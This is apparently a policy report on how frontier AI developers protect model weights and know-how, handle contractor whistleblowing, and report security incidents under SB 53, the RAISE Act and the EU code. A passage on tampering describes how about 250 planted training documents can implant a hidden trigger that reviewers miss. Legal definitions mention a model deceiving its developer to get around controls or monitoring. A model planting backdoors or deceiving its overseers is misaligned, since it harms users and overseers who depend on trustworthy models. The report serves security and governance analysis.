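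RAND says the intruders in the Okta case gained access to 366 companies. That number was Okta's early estimate of the maximum. Okta found in its final investigation that the intruders had actively controlled the workstation for 25 minutes and viewed data from two customers. Revocation was fast once someone noticed the intrusion, but establishing what had happened took almost three months, partly because Okta had to wait for its vendor's investigation.

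### Anthropic's ASL-3 measures and the people they leave out

Anthropic put many of these controls into practice in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) standard. The standard is meant to make the model harder to use for catastrophic harm and to protect its weights from theft, according to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 was dangerous enough to need the standard, but could no longer rule it out.

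In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic highlighted ten controls, several of which resemble measures RAND recommended. A second employee has to approve requests to access the weights. Bandwidth limits slow large transfers and make them easier to detect. Only approved devices managed by Anthropic can log in to systems that contain weights, and privileged users of its cloud systems have to prove their identity again every hour. If someone steals a valid credential and uses it from an unapproved network, the system rejects the request.

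The standard does not cover states that target Anthropic specifically, or roughly ten other groups with state-level resources. On 14 May 2025, about a week before it released Opus 4, Anthropic changed a footnote in its policy to exclude all sophisticated insiders and all insiders compromised by a state. Previously, the policy had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders compromised by a state.

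The risk report defines a sophisticated insider by access more than skill, as anyone who has persistent access to systems that process model weights or can request time-limited access. ASL-3 therefore excludes the people best placed to steal the weights, and replacing their standing access with short grants does not bring them into scope. Anthropic may simply be candid about what it cannot yet guarantee, since two-party authorization and bandwidth limits would still hinder these insiders. But ASL-3 differs from RAND's SL3, which is meant to withstand insiders as senior as a leading researcher.

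The ten controls that Anthropic highlights also concern the weights and the systems around them. None limits what a contractor can ask a model on a human-feedback platform. The lack of biological-weapons filters on those platforms therefore did not contradict anything Anthropic had published about the security of its weights.

Anthropic has since substantially rewritten the policy behind the standard, issuing version 3.0 on 24 February 2026. Earlier versions committed the company to pause development if it could not put adequate protections in place in time, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* by GovAI, an AI governance research centre. In version 3.0, Anthropic kept the ASL-3 label but dropped the fixed lists of required controls, which it had found too rigid. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which reached version 3.4 on 8 July 2026, provides for regular risk reports and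 outside review of them. A fixed list could become outdated, but it let outsiders check whether a particular control was missing. Under the newer policy, they depend more on what Anthropic chooses to describe in each report.

### What other developers have published

In June 2024, OpenAI described research systems in which access to stored weights required approval from more than one person, an internal service issued permissions that expired, and the research network could send data only to approved internet addresses. The second version of its Preparedness Framework, from April 2025, requires stronger security for models with "High" capabilities. It lists least privilege, layered defences and independent audits only as examples, so OpenAI can meet the requirement in other ways.

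Google DeepMind ties its policy to RAND's security levels. The third version of its Frontier Safety Framework, from September 2025, recommends security roughly equivalent to SL2 for models that could give significant help with biological or chemical weapons. It recommends SL3 for models that could greatly accelerate AI research and SL4 for models that could automate it. Because the levels are RAND's, readers can look up what they require, including the SL4 ban on third-party access. However, Google DeepMind also argues that one company's precautions are worth much less if others do not follow, which leaves room for it to do less than it recommends.

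In December 2025, Stelling, Murray and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI published *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, which scored twelve such policies against 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34% and the Canadian company Cohere last with 8%. The median was 18%.

They count containment (security against a model's theft or escape) as part of risk treatment, along with safeguards against misuse and evidence that a model is safe. The median score for risk treatment was 21%. A company that copied the best commitment any rival had made on each criterion would have scored 54%, so companies could make up much of the shortfall without solving new technical problems. Companies often promised to develop protections later instead of specifying them in advance, and phrases such as "as appropriate"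 made it hard to tell whether they had kept a promise.

None of the study's four dimensions is specifically about vendors, so a developer could improve its score considerably without saying anything about who labels its data or which models those people can use. The scores also measure written commitments, as Stelling and colleagues acknowledge, and a company may do more or less than it publishes.

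### Know-how cannot be locked up like a file

RAND itself published the first of the 2026 criticisms. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026) extends the framework to the techniques and design knowledge that make models better or cheaper. Between 2012 and 2023, improvements in these techniques halved the computing power language models needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. A competitor who learned the right techniques could save years of work.

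This know-how exists in code, documents, chat messages and people's memories, and some of it fits into a few lines of code or a short conversation. Egress control does almost nothing to protect it. At 400 kilobytes an hour, a rate RAND suggested in 2024, a two-kilobyte note describing a training method would leave a protected server in 18 seconds.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identify 44 ways for know-how to leak. The experts they consulted rated human and organisational weaknesses as highly feasible routes even for the least capable attackers. In the 2024 study, those attackers had almost no chance of bribing an insider. Part of the difference is that know-how often leaks by accident, for instance when an employee says too much at a conference, where an amateur may only have to listen.

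Their main remedy is *compartmentalization*, which applies least privilege to knowledge by dividing information so that few people know a complete method. The instructions a labelling vendor receives can reveal what a developer is trying to teach its model, so a developer might split a sensitive project among several vendors and tell each one only what its part requires. That would limit what one breach could expose, but it would add vendors to check and make inconsistent work harder to spot. At the two highest levels, compartmentalization would come with isolated facilities and limits on researchers' travel, remote work and communication, which could slow research considerably.

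Weight security still matters despite the criticism. RAND had conceded in 2024 that a model's design was harder to protect than its weights, partly because an engineer can remember it. The newer framework also requires suitable protection for the weights first, since weights can reveal some of the techniques behind them. But a developer cannot assume that its vendors are harmless because none of them can reach the weights.

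### Tampering needs other defences

The other criticism, from IAPS, is that RAND gave developers a framework for keeping models secret, but nobody has produced an equivalent for keeping them free of hidden modifications. RAND deliberately left out the poisoning of training data, which IAPS considers the main way to tamper with a model, because it is unlikely to help anyone steal weights.

Controls on outgoing data cannot stop data poisoning, because the harmful material travels inward. IAPS cites an experiment in which researchers at Anthropic needed only 250 malicious documents to plant a hidden trigger in models ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. If one of the 300 contractors in the earlier example wrote ten training examples a day, that person would produce 900 in 90 days. Reducing the contractor's access from 90 days to 40 hours would make theft harder, but the contractor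 would still be writing training data during those hours. The experiment's result may not apply directly to contractors' examples, because developers use them differently from the general text a model learns from first.

Checking samples has limited value because a reviewer may not recognise a planted example. A reviewer who read a random 1% of all the examples would have about a 92% chance of opening at least one of 250 planted ones, but it could look harmless until the trigger appears in the model's input.

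IAPS proposes protecting training systems with access controls, logs that nobody can alter and programmes against insider threats, and RAND's measures do help with this. It also recommends that developers record where each piece of training data came from, examine finished models for hidden behaviour, and monitor models in use on the assumption that some tampering will escape notice. Against tampering through a labelling vendor, the record of origin is probably the most useful measure, because a developer could use it to find and remove everything a suspected contractor had written.

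IAPS admits that all these methods are underdeveloped. It also wants US intelligence agencies to test developers' defences and private security companies to try to poison developers' models. Those testers would need access to the training process, so a developer that took the advice would have to open some of its most sensitive systems to more outsiders.

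## 2024 to 2026: channels for staff and contractors to report suspicions

Giving more outsiders access to a developer's systems means more people might notice something wrong. Whether they report it depends on having a working channel and on what their contracts allow them to say. Until 2024, the leading developers had published very little about their reporting channels or these contract terms.

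### The dispute over OpenAI's agreements

In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI was asking departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or reveal that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused risked losing their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned as part of their pay. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that the clause allowing it to do so should not have been there. OpenAI then told former employees that they would keep their equity, and released most of them from the ban on criticism.

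A confidentiality clause bars an employee from disclosing particular information, such as details of weak access controls they have seen. A *non-disparagement clause* bars criticism of the company, such as calling its security poor, even if the criticism reveals nothing secret.

On 4 June 2024, eleven current and former employees of OpenAI and two of Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, six of them anonymously. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal conduct, while many of the risks that worried them involved no illegal conduct. They asked developers to stop enforcing bans on criticism about risks, to support open criticism, and to create an anonymous way to report concerns to the board, regulators and an independent expert body. They accepted that companies need to protect trade secrets,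 but asked them not to retaliate against people who went public after the other routes had failed.

In July, whistleblowers took the dispute to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets and pays rewards for useful tips. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Whistleblowers*, they alleged that OpenAI's agreements could penalise staff who took concerns to federal regulators and made staff give up their right to those rewards.

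The same month, *The New York Times*, in its report on the 2023 intrusion, described the case of Leopold Aschenbrenner, an employee who had written to OpenAI's board that the company was doing too little to stop foreign adversaries from stealing its secrets. OpenAI dismissed him in spring 2024. He said the company had cited a leak of other information but that the real reason was political. OpenAI said his security concerns had not led to his departure. Outsiders cannot tell who is right. Colleagues considering a similar memo probably could not either, and that uncertainty alone may have discouraged them.

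In October, OpenAI (2024) published its Raising Concerns Policy, the first such document from a leading developer. The three-page policy covered employees and contractors and offered a line for anonymous reports. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that advises people inside AI companies, reviewed this version and its successor in *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026). One of its main criticisms of the 2024 version was that OpenAI's legal team controlled the process, because a company's lawyers must act in the company's interest, which may differ from the reporter's.

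### What developers have published since

In January, OpenAI (2026) replaced the policy with a 13-page version that puts a compliance team in charge. It separates *misconduct*, which includes improper access to systems and bypassing access controls, from *AI safety concerns*, such as weak safeguards against misuse. Investigators examine credible allegations of misconduct. For safety concerns, the compliance team asks experts whether the right people have made an informed decision, and can refer the matter to senior leaders or the board's safety committee. OpenAI states that this review is not a formal investigation.

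The distinction makes sense for disagreements about research, where an investigator would have nothing to find. It works less well for unintentional security failures. If a contractor noticed that a human-feedback platform had no filter for biological weapons content, there might be no culprit or broken rule. The report could then go to a review of whether managers had decided soundly, even though nobody had made a decision about the filter.

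AIWI judged that the new version significantly or partially addressed 8 of its 13 recommendations, including three of the five it considered critical. It still found no way to appeal an outcome and no direct way for people making reports to reach the board's safety committee. AIWI had discussed its criticisms with OpenAI's leadership beforehand, although OpenAI told it that a revision was already under way.

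In December 2025, Anthropic published a narrower procedure, for reporting breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) points out that other misconduct falls under separate policies, which were not public at the time. Reports go through an outside company's anonymous reporting service to the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the policy, or to Anthropic's president if they concern that officer. Anthropic wrote the procedure for employees and board members, though it also seems open to research partners and outside testers.

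In the July 2026 version of the policy, Anthropic promises staff a choice of recipients, including an executive who does not report to the officer. The board receives quarterly updates on all reports, whether or not an investigation has confirmed them. At least one board member must receive any report about the officer's own conduct. Anthropic's president has sat on its board, so one person could satisfy both this rule and the earlier one.

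Anthropic also promises not to use non-disparagement clauses to stop employees, former employees and job candidates from raising safety concerns in public, but that list does not include contractors. Subject matter is another limit, because a contractor who runs private projects on an unreleased model does not necessarily cause a breach of the Responsible Scaling Policy.

Contractors have few obvious alternatives. Anthropic's Transparency Hub lists an emergency alert system, a general forum and the anonymous channel for employees. Outsiders can report software vulnerabilities through a form or a reward programme, and users can report unsafe model behaviour by email. A vendor's worker could use one of these, but none is meant for reporting a suspicion that a colleague is misusing a login. Anthropic's vendor code includes a flow-down clause. According to the company's summary, the code covers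 legal compliance, labour rights, responsible sourcing and data protection. The summary does not mention a reporting channel for the vendor's workers.

Other large developers have published less. As of January 2026, xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had not released their whistleblowing policies.

### How a working channel handles one suspicion

OpenAI opens its reporting policy to its *extended workforce*, which includes people employed by vendors. In a footnote, OpenAI asks them to report misconduct to their own employer first, unless it involves an OpenAI employee or is an emergency. The employer then tells OpenAI "as appropriate". For example, a contractor at a labelling vendor who suspects that a colleague there is sharing a login to an unreleased model would be asked to tell the vendor first, unless it was an emergency.

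This arrangement works for a dispute between two of the vendor's workers. But it also sends a report about a shared login to the vendor, which has a reason to keep it quiet. The contractor could treat the shared login as an emergency and report it directly to OpenAI, but would have to guess whether OpenAI would consider it one. A safer rule would be to report any suspicion about access to a model to the developer and the vendor at the same time.

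Anonymous reporting usually takes place through a web form or telephone line, with a mailbox that lets investigators ask questions without learning who the reporter is. OpenAI states that it cannot use technical data from its reporting line to identify anyone. The content of a report may still identify the reporter, for example if it describes events on a particular shift and only four people work on the project. A careful investigator therefore asks which details are safe to use before confronting anyone.

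Someone outside the suspect's chain of command should make the first check, and needs to establish only whether the suspicion is plausible and how urgent it is. OpenAI checks for conflicts of interest before it assigns a report of misconduct. If the suspect works for a vendor, the chain of command includes the vendor's managers, which is another reason for the developer to do the check itself.

Next, before anyone questions the suspect, the developer should save a copy of the logs where no administrator who might be involved can reach it. Suppose the developer deletes login records after 30 days. The account sharing begins on day 0, the contractor tells the vendor on day 20, and the vendor tells the developer on day 34. By then the records from the first four days are gone, and the developer may never learn who used the account at the start. If the contractor had told the developer directly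 on day 20, all the records would still have existed.

While the facts are unclear, the developer can require a new login with a hardware key, remove the account's access to the unreleased model, or suspend the account. The choice depends on what the account can reach. An account that can read model weights should probably lose that access at once, while the developer can take a day to investigate before limiting one that can only rate fixed answers. Any limit may warn the suspect, so the developer should preserve the logs first. Suspension can also cost an innocent contractor several days' pay. Covering that pay would cost the developer little and would make colleagues less reluctant to report.

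Investigators compare the logs with working hours and locations, and hear the suspect's explanation. Two logins from different cities may mean that someone shared a password or that a contractor was travelling. At OpenAI, the investigator takes the findings to the appropriate manager to agree on the outcome and any discipline. This is normal company practice, but it gives managers influence over cases that may embarrass them.

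Someone who reports a suspicion and hears nothing may give up or go to the press. OpenAI aims to acknowledge a report of misconduct within two business days and provide an update within 30 days. For certain complaints, including retaliation, it may also check on the person who made the report 30 to 45 days after closing the case. These intervals are sensible for keeping a person informed but far too slow for closing an account. OpenAI's published steps do not include preserving logs or limiting access during an investigation, although its security staff may well do both.

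People who suspect a manager need a way to report it without going through that manager. OpenAI may notify its board's audit committee of serious allegations, and staff can go to an outside authority at any time without telling the company. Their protection from being fired for doing so depends on the law as much as on the policy. AIWI warns that a company's promise not to retaliate may not be legally enforceable.

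### Whom the law protects

California's SB 53 created the first whistleblower rules written for developers of the most advanced models, effective 1 January 2026. Labor Code section 1107 defines a *covered employee* as one responsible for "assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Covered employees may report a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a *catastrophic risk*, even if nobody has broken a law. They can go to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or someone in the company with the power to act.

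It is unclear how many people SB 53's whistleblower protections cover. A broad reading includes anyone who works on information security, while a narrow one includes only part of a safety team, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*. The law also sets a high threshold for a catastrophic risk, which must threaten death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The incident must also involve a model helping with certain weapons, committing certain crimes without meaningful human supervision, or escaping control.

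A suspicion about a shared login would rarely qualify under SB 53. Even the theft of model weights is a critical safety incident only if it results in death, injury, or property damage or loss. But California's general whistleblower law protects any employee who has reasonable cause to believe that a report discloses a violation of the law. Theft and much unauthorised computer access are illegal, so an employee could often rely on the general law instead.

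Both laws protect employees, which still leaves out independent contractors. California legislators dropped contractors from SB 53 late in drafting. The March 2025 draft covered all of a developer's employees, according to California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53* (2025). By July the bill also protected contractors, according to California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). It would have stopped developers from silencing vendors, and the vendors' employees, whose services related to catastrophic risk. That clause would clearly have helped outside testers, but it might not have helped people who rate ordinary answers, since their work has little to do with assessing catastrophic risk. The July draft also counted unauthorised access to weights as a critical safety incident, even if no harm resulted.

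San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* reports that the law's final amendment narrowed whistleblower protections to a developer's own employees, in an industry where contractors often outnumber them. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* also criticises the law for excluding consultants and external auditors.

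Some contractors may still have a claim. The law firm Greenberg Traurig notes in *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) that California defines "employee" broadly and can hold two companies jointly responsible for one worker. It advises developers to review their contracts with service providers. The Institute for Law & AI thinks a contractor who works full-time for one developer on a long contract could argue in court for employee status. Someone who rates answers for a few hours a week through a vendor would have a much harder case against the developer, but if the vendor employs that person in California, the general law still restrains the vendor.

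SB 53 also requires large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, to run an anonymous reporting channel for covered employees. The developer must update the reporter every month and share the reports and responses with its officers and directors every quarter, except any officer or director whom a report accuses. AIWI found that OpenAI's policy does not commit the company to the monthly or quarterly updates, though it may provide them anyway. The policy opens the anonymous line to everyone, including contractors, which is more than the law requires.

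Under SB 53, good faith is enough to use the anonymous channel, but protection from retaliation requires reasonable cause to believe the report. A covered employee with an honest but weakly supported suspicion can therefore use the channel properly and still have no claim under SB 53 if the developer discovers who sent the report and retaliates. The state can fine a company up to $10,000 for retaliation, about ten minutes of revenue for a developer with $500 million in annual revenue. A lawsuit is a more serious threat, because once an employee shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, the developer must prove with clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway.

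The EU Whistleblower Directive, which member states had to put into national law by December 2021, is much broader. Article 4, in the consolidated text from the European Union (2024), covers self-employed people and anyone working under the supervision of contractors, subcontractors and suppliers. This includes a vendor's workers and those of the vendor's own suppliers. However, companies must open their internal channels only to their own workers, and opening them to contractors is optional. A contractor can therefore have legal protection but no channel at the developer, and can report to a public authority instead.

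The directive protects people who report breaches of EU law in listed fields, which only recently came to include the AI Act. The European Commission's AI Office, which enforces the act's rules for general-purpose models, runs a whistleblower tool for people working with AI providers. The office gives feedback on its follow-up within three months, or six in exceptional cases, according to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. Until 2 August 2026, people who used the tool to report breaches of the act relied mainly on confidentiality because the directive's protection did not automatically apply. The protection has applied since that date, when the Commission also began enforcing the act, according to its *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

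The AI Act requires adequate cybersecurity for the most powerful general-purpose models, so a contractor who reported that a developer had left such a model open to outsiders could be reporting a breach of EU law. A colleague's misuse of a login would less clearly be a breach. The EU Whistleblower Directive also works through European national laws, so a contractor in Kenya or the Philippines who rates answers for an American developer would probably get little protection from it.

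The United States has no equivalent federal law for AI. Senator Chuck Grassley and colleagues from both parties introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would protect independent contractors as well as employees, and it covers security weaknesses that could let someone steal AI technology, which makes it the closest match to the reports discussed here. AIWI noted in January 2026 that Congress had not enacted it. If it does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, it will have to be reintroduced. Under a 2018 Supreme Court ruling, the Dodd-Frank Act, a financial reform law, does not protect staff from retaliation if they report only inside the company and not to the SEC. Staff who follow a company's request to report internally first can therefore be less protected.

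| Law | Date of application | Position of a contractor who works through a vendor |
|---|---|---|
| California's general whistleblower law | In force before SB 53 | No protection as an independent contractor; a vendor's employee has protection against the vendor |
| California's SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | No protection unless a court treats the contractor as the developer's employee |
| New York's general whistleblower law | In force before SB 53 | Protects contractors; covers dangers to public health as well as illegal acts |
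| EU Whistleblower Directive | 2 August 2026 for breaches of the AI Act | Protection if the report concerns a breach of EU law within the directive's scope |
| US AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Not enacted as of January 2026 | Would protect independent contractors |

### Whether people know and trust the channels

Most of the evidence concerns companies' written policies rather than workers' experience of them. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, sent developers a questionnaire about their whistleblowing policies. In the answers it published in *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), OpenAI pointed to its public policy, xAI and Anthropic reported policies that were not public, and the Chinese developer Z.ai preferred not to answer. In an earlier round, xAI said that its policy applied only to its own employees, according to the institute's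 *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025). The companies were describing their own policies, so the answers cannot show whether workers would agree with the descriptions.

Of the six developers on AIWI's scorecard, OpenAI and Anthropic had published at least part of their reporting policies by December 2025, while Google DeepMind, xAI, Meta and Mistral had published fragments or nothing. AIWI rates how open each company is about its system, not the quality of the system, the company's culture or its past treatment of people who reported concerns, so a developer could score well with an excellent policy that nobody uses. AIWI's next level of transparency would require figures on use and outcomes, such as the number of reports, the share sent anonymously and the rate of retaliation. Anthropic has committed to monitoring and reviewing its system, but not to publishing the results.

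Neither scorecard includes a survey of staff or contractors. *Call on AI companies publish your whistleblowing policies* reports that some of the AI company insiders AIWI interviewed did not know, understand or trust their internal channels. Interviews can reveal why people stay silent but are a poor basis for estimating how many do. AIWI has also designed a survey of insiders about which concerns they could raise, what stops them and which channels they would use. To keep out impostors, AIWI recruits respondents through controlled routes and includes questions that only someone inside the organisation could easily answer. Those questions may also screen out contractors, who can spend months on a human-feedback platform without learning how the developer works. There seems to be no published figure for the share of AI company staff, let alone contractors, who know or trust their reporting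 channel.

AIWI told Transformer, for its article *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, that an AI company it did not name had sent it a cease-and-desist letter over its campaign. AIWI had been surveying the company's employees on whether they would support internal whistleblowing channels.

Figures from other industries help a little. Of the people whose tips led to successful SEC cases in 2021, 75% had first reported inside their company. Among the retaliation cases the SEC has documented, 95% involved people who had reported internally first. If both figures described the same group, people who started inside would have suffered retaliation at about six times the rate of the others:

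(95% ÷ 75%) ÷ (5% ÷ 25%) ≈ 6.3.

The two figures cover different groups, however, and a company can hardly punish someone if it never hears about their confidential tip to a regulator. The comparison therefore doesn't show that internal channels are badly run, but it does suggest why an anonymous line matters more than a promise of fair treatment. Neither figure is specific to AI companies or contractors.

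From 1 January 2027, California's attorney general must publish an anonymised annual summary of the reports the office has reviewed from covered employees. The summary will exclude reports from contractors and suspicions raised only within a company.

### The case for secrecy

Developers have good reasons to keep reports private. An employee explaining a security problem may accidentally reveal a valuable training method. Publicly reporting that a platform lacks biological-weapons filters while it is still running would tell would-be misusers where to go. Delaney and colleagues also want developers to describe their safeguards against insiders to regulators in a confidential annex, because a public description could guide a dishonest employee.

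These arguments concern who should receive a report and when, but they don't justify having no channel, since an employee with a trusted recipient has less reason to go to a journalist. California exempts covered employees' reports from its public-records law and requires the attorney general to leave trade secrets and security details out of the annual summary. EU law protects public disclosures only in limited circumstances, such as when an authority has failed to act in time or the danger is imminent. The signatories of the 2024 open letter also accepted that going public should be a last resort.

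An authority that receives confidential reports may not understand them or be able to act on them. The Institute for Law & AI notes that California's attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene in a catastrophic risk when nobody has broken the law, and that the state agencies need more expertise. A regulator that stores detailed reports about several developers' weak points also becomes a target for thieves. Both problems call for better-equipped regulators, but neither justifies a developer keeping its own board uninformed.

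False accusations are hard to deal with when reports are anonymous, because a reporter with a grudge can get a rival suspended without being questioned. OpenAI does not protect people who knowingly make false reports, but it can't discipline a reporter it can't identify. The best safeguard for the accused is probably the log that would prove misuse, since it can also show that nothing happened. Investigators should keep the suspect's name as confidential as the reporter's until they have checked the log.

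Secrecy about the reporting procedure is much harder to defend. Contractors cannot use a channel without knowing who may report, who reads the reports and how soon an answer is due, and a thief would learn almost nothing from those details. Developers could reach many contractors by adding a clause to their existing vendor contracts. The clause could state that no confidentiality term prevents a worker from reporting suspected misuse to the developer or an authority, and could require the vendor to give every worker the reporting address. If vendors also had to include it in their subcontracts, as a flow-down clause, it would cover the smaller agencies that recruit many of those workers.

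## 2025 and 2026: legal duties to report security incidents

Employees and contractors can mostly choose whether to report a suspicion, but developers must report certain incidents to the authorities. The rules are in California's SB 53, the safety and security chapter of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. They differ most over incidents in which nobody gets hurt, which probably include most misuse of access by contractors and vendors.

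### What each text requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers companies that have used, or intend to use, more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations to train a model. They must report any *critical safety incident*, a term that covers four situations:

- Someone accesses, changes or removes a model's weights without authorisation, and death or bodily injury results.
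- A catastrophic risk (over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage) becomes real and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Deception in a test designed to provoke it does not count.

If nobody has been harmed, a developer must report only deception by a model. SB 53's whistleblower rules use a broader definition that also counts property damage, but that definition does not affect what a developer must report.

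The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same definition and computing threshold. According to Pozza, Scott and White in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, Governor Kathy Hochul signed an amendment that brought the act closer to California's law but kept a much shorter deadline.

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents. They can comply by following the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) or in another way, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. Unlike the two states, the EU treats a serious cybersecurity breach as reportable in itself. The EU's examples include the exfiltration of model weights, which the code's glossary defines to cover unauthorised access to stored weights as well as their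 transfer.

| | California: SB 53 | EU: code of practice | New York: RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reportable incident | Unauthorised access to, or change or removal of, weights; harm from a catastrophic risk; loss of control; a model's deception of its developer | Disruption of critical infrastructure; serious cybersecurity breach; death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; breach of fundamental-rights law | Same as California |
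| Threshold of harm | Death or bodily injury for weights and loss of control; catastrophic scale for the second type; none for deception, if it shows materially greater catastrophic risk | None beyond the breach itself for cybersecurity; otherwise the harm listed above | Same as California |
| Deadline | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 2 days for infrastructure; 5 for cybersecurity; 10 for a death; 15 for other harm | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
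| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services; for imminent risks, a suitable authority such as the police | The EU's AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | A new office in the Department of Financial Services; for imminent risks, a suitable authority |
| Confidentiality | Exempt from the public-records law; the state may share reports with other authorities | The AI Act's confidentiality rules apply | Exempt from the public-records law; the office may share reports with other authorities |
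| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | None in the code; under the AI Act, 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| Status in December 2026 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Duties since 2 August 2025; enforcement since 2 August 2026 | Signed; takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

For a developer with $10 billion in annual revenue, the EU's maximum fine would be $300 million, or 300 times California's maximum for one unreported incident. Both states' penalties apply only to large developers, those with over $500 million in annual revenue. A smaller company that trains a model above the computing threshold must still report incidents but faces no fine under either act if it doesn't.

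The EU's rule on stolen weights may be weaker than it looks. Article 3 of the AI Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights obligations, or serious harm to property or the environment. That list does not include cybersecurity breaches, and under the code's glossary, the act's definitions prevail over competing ones. Recital 115 of the act, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, covers model leaks under security, separately from the duty to report incidents.

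A developer that has signed the code has committed to reporting a theft of weights within five days. A developer that has not signed, such as Meta, which declined to in 2025, could argue that a theft with no further consequences is not a serious incident. The AI Office could reply that losing a valuable model is serious harm to property. The Commission's draft guidance on serious incidents does not settle the question, because it covers only high-risk AI systems, not general-purpose models, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked*.

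### When the clock starts

In California, the 15 days run from "discovering" the incident, a word the act does not define. A developer could take it to mean the first credible sign of an incident or the end of an investigation. New York's 72 hours run from when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, or learns enough facts to reasonably believe that one has. The New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* presents the reasonable-belief rule as going further than California's law. Under the EU code, the time runs from when a developer becomes aware of its model's involvement in the incident, and a reasonably likely suspicion is enough.

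None of the three texts addresses whether a vendor's knowledge counts as the developer's. Courts sometimes treat a company as knowing what its agent has learned while acting for it. But a cloud host or labelling vendor is usually an independent business, so that argument might well fail. New York's act lets a developer argue that somebody else was responsible for the harm, but this does not extend the reporting deadline.

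In the earlier example of an intruder on a sub-supplier's platform, the vendor hears on day 23 of the intrusion and the developer on day 26. Suppose the intruder took model weights and someone has been injured as a result, so that both state laws apply. Suppose also that each company has enough facts for a reasonable belief as soon as it hears.

| Text | Last day to report if only the developer's knowledge counts | Last day if the vendor's knowledge counts too |
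|---|---|---|
| New York's RAISE Act | Day 29 | Day 26 |
| EU code of practice | Day 31 | Day 28 |
| California's SB 53 | Day 41 | Day 38 |

If California's reporting period began only when the developer finished an investigation on day 40, the report would not be due until day 55. Even New York's rule does not shorten the 26 days before the developer hears of the intrusion. A developer whose vendor contracts allow slow notice also gets more time before it has to report, which is a poor incentive. Treating the vendor's knowledge as the developer's would remove that incentive but could be unfair. In the example, New York's deadline would expire on the day the developer first heard of the intrusion.

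Outsiders can shorten the delay by reporting directly. California and New York must each provide a way for members of the public to report critical safety incidents, although officials are required to review only the reports from developers. Signatories of the EU code promise to tell users and other third parties about any direct channels for reporting serious incidents to the developer or the authorities. A vendor could use these routes without waiting for its client, but none of the three texts requires it to.

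The rules also differ on what a report must contain. California and New York require the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of a model. Under the EU code, an initial report also includes the start and end dates, the harm, the chain of events and the developer's response. The developer then sends updates at least every four weeks and a final report, with an analysis of the causes, within 60 days of the incident's resolution. The Commission published a matching form in November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*.

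The EU's start and end dates should help show how long access stayed open, but the states' single date may not. None of the texts explicitly calls for the developer to report how it found the incident or whom else it has told. Without that information, a regulator will find it hard to tell a developer with good monitoring from one that depends on outside tips.

### Three invented cases

The three cases below are set after the RAISE Act takes effect and involve a large developer that has signed the EU code and operates in Europe, California and New York.

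In the first case, a contractor at a labelling vendor uses an unreleased model for a private project without permission and takes nothing. Both state laws cover unreleased models, but neither requires a report here because the contractor only exchanged messages with the model and did not access its weights, and nobody was injured.

Under the EU code, the contractor's use would be a reportable incident only if it amounted to a serious cybersecurity breach. The code does not define "serious", and one person's private project would probably fall short. The developer might have to treat it as a *near miss*, meaning that a serious incident could have happened but did not. Signatories must update the risk report they give the AI Office if a near miss materially undermines their reasons for considering a model's risks acceptable. One contractor's misuse would rarely do so, so the AI Office would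 usually not learn of it.

If someone copies a model's weights from a cloud host and nobody is hurt, neither state requires a report, no matter how much money the developer loses. The July 2025 draft of SB 53 would have required one.

If the thief later used the model in an attack that killed someone, the theft would become reportable in both states once the developer discovered the connection, which could take months. The cloud host has no separate duty to report, even if it is also a large AI developer, because both acts cover only incidents involving a company's own models.

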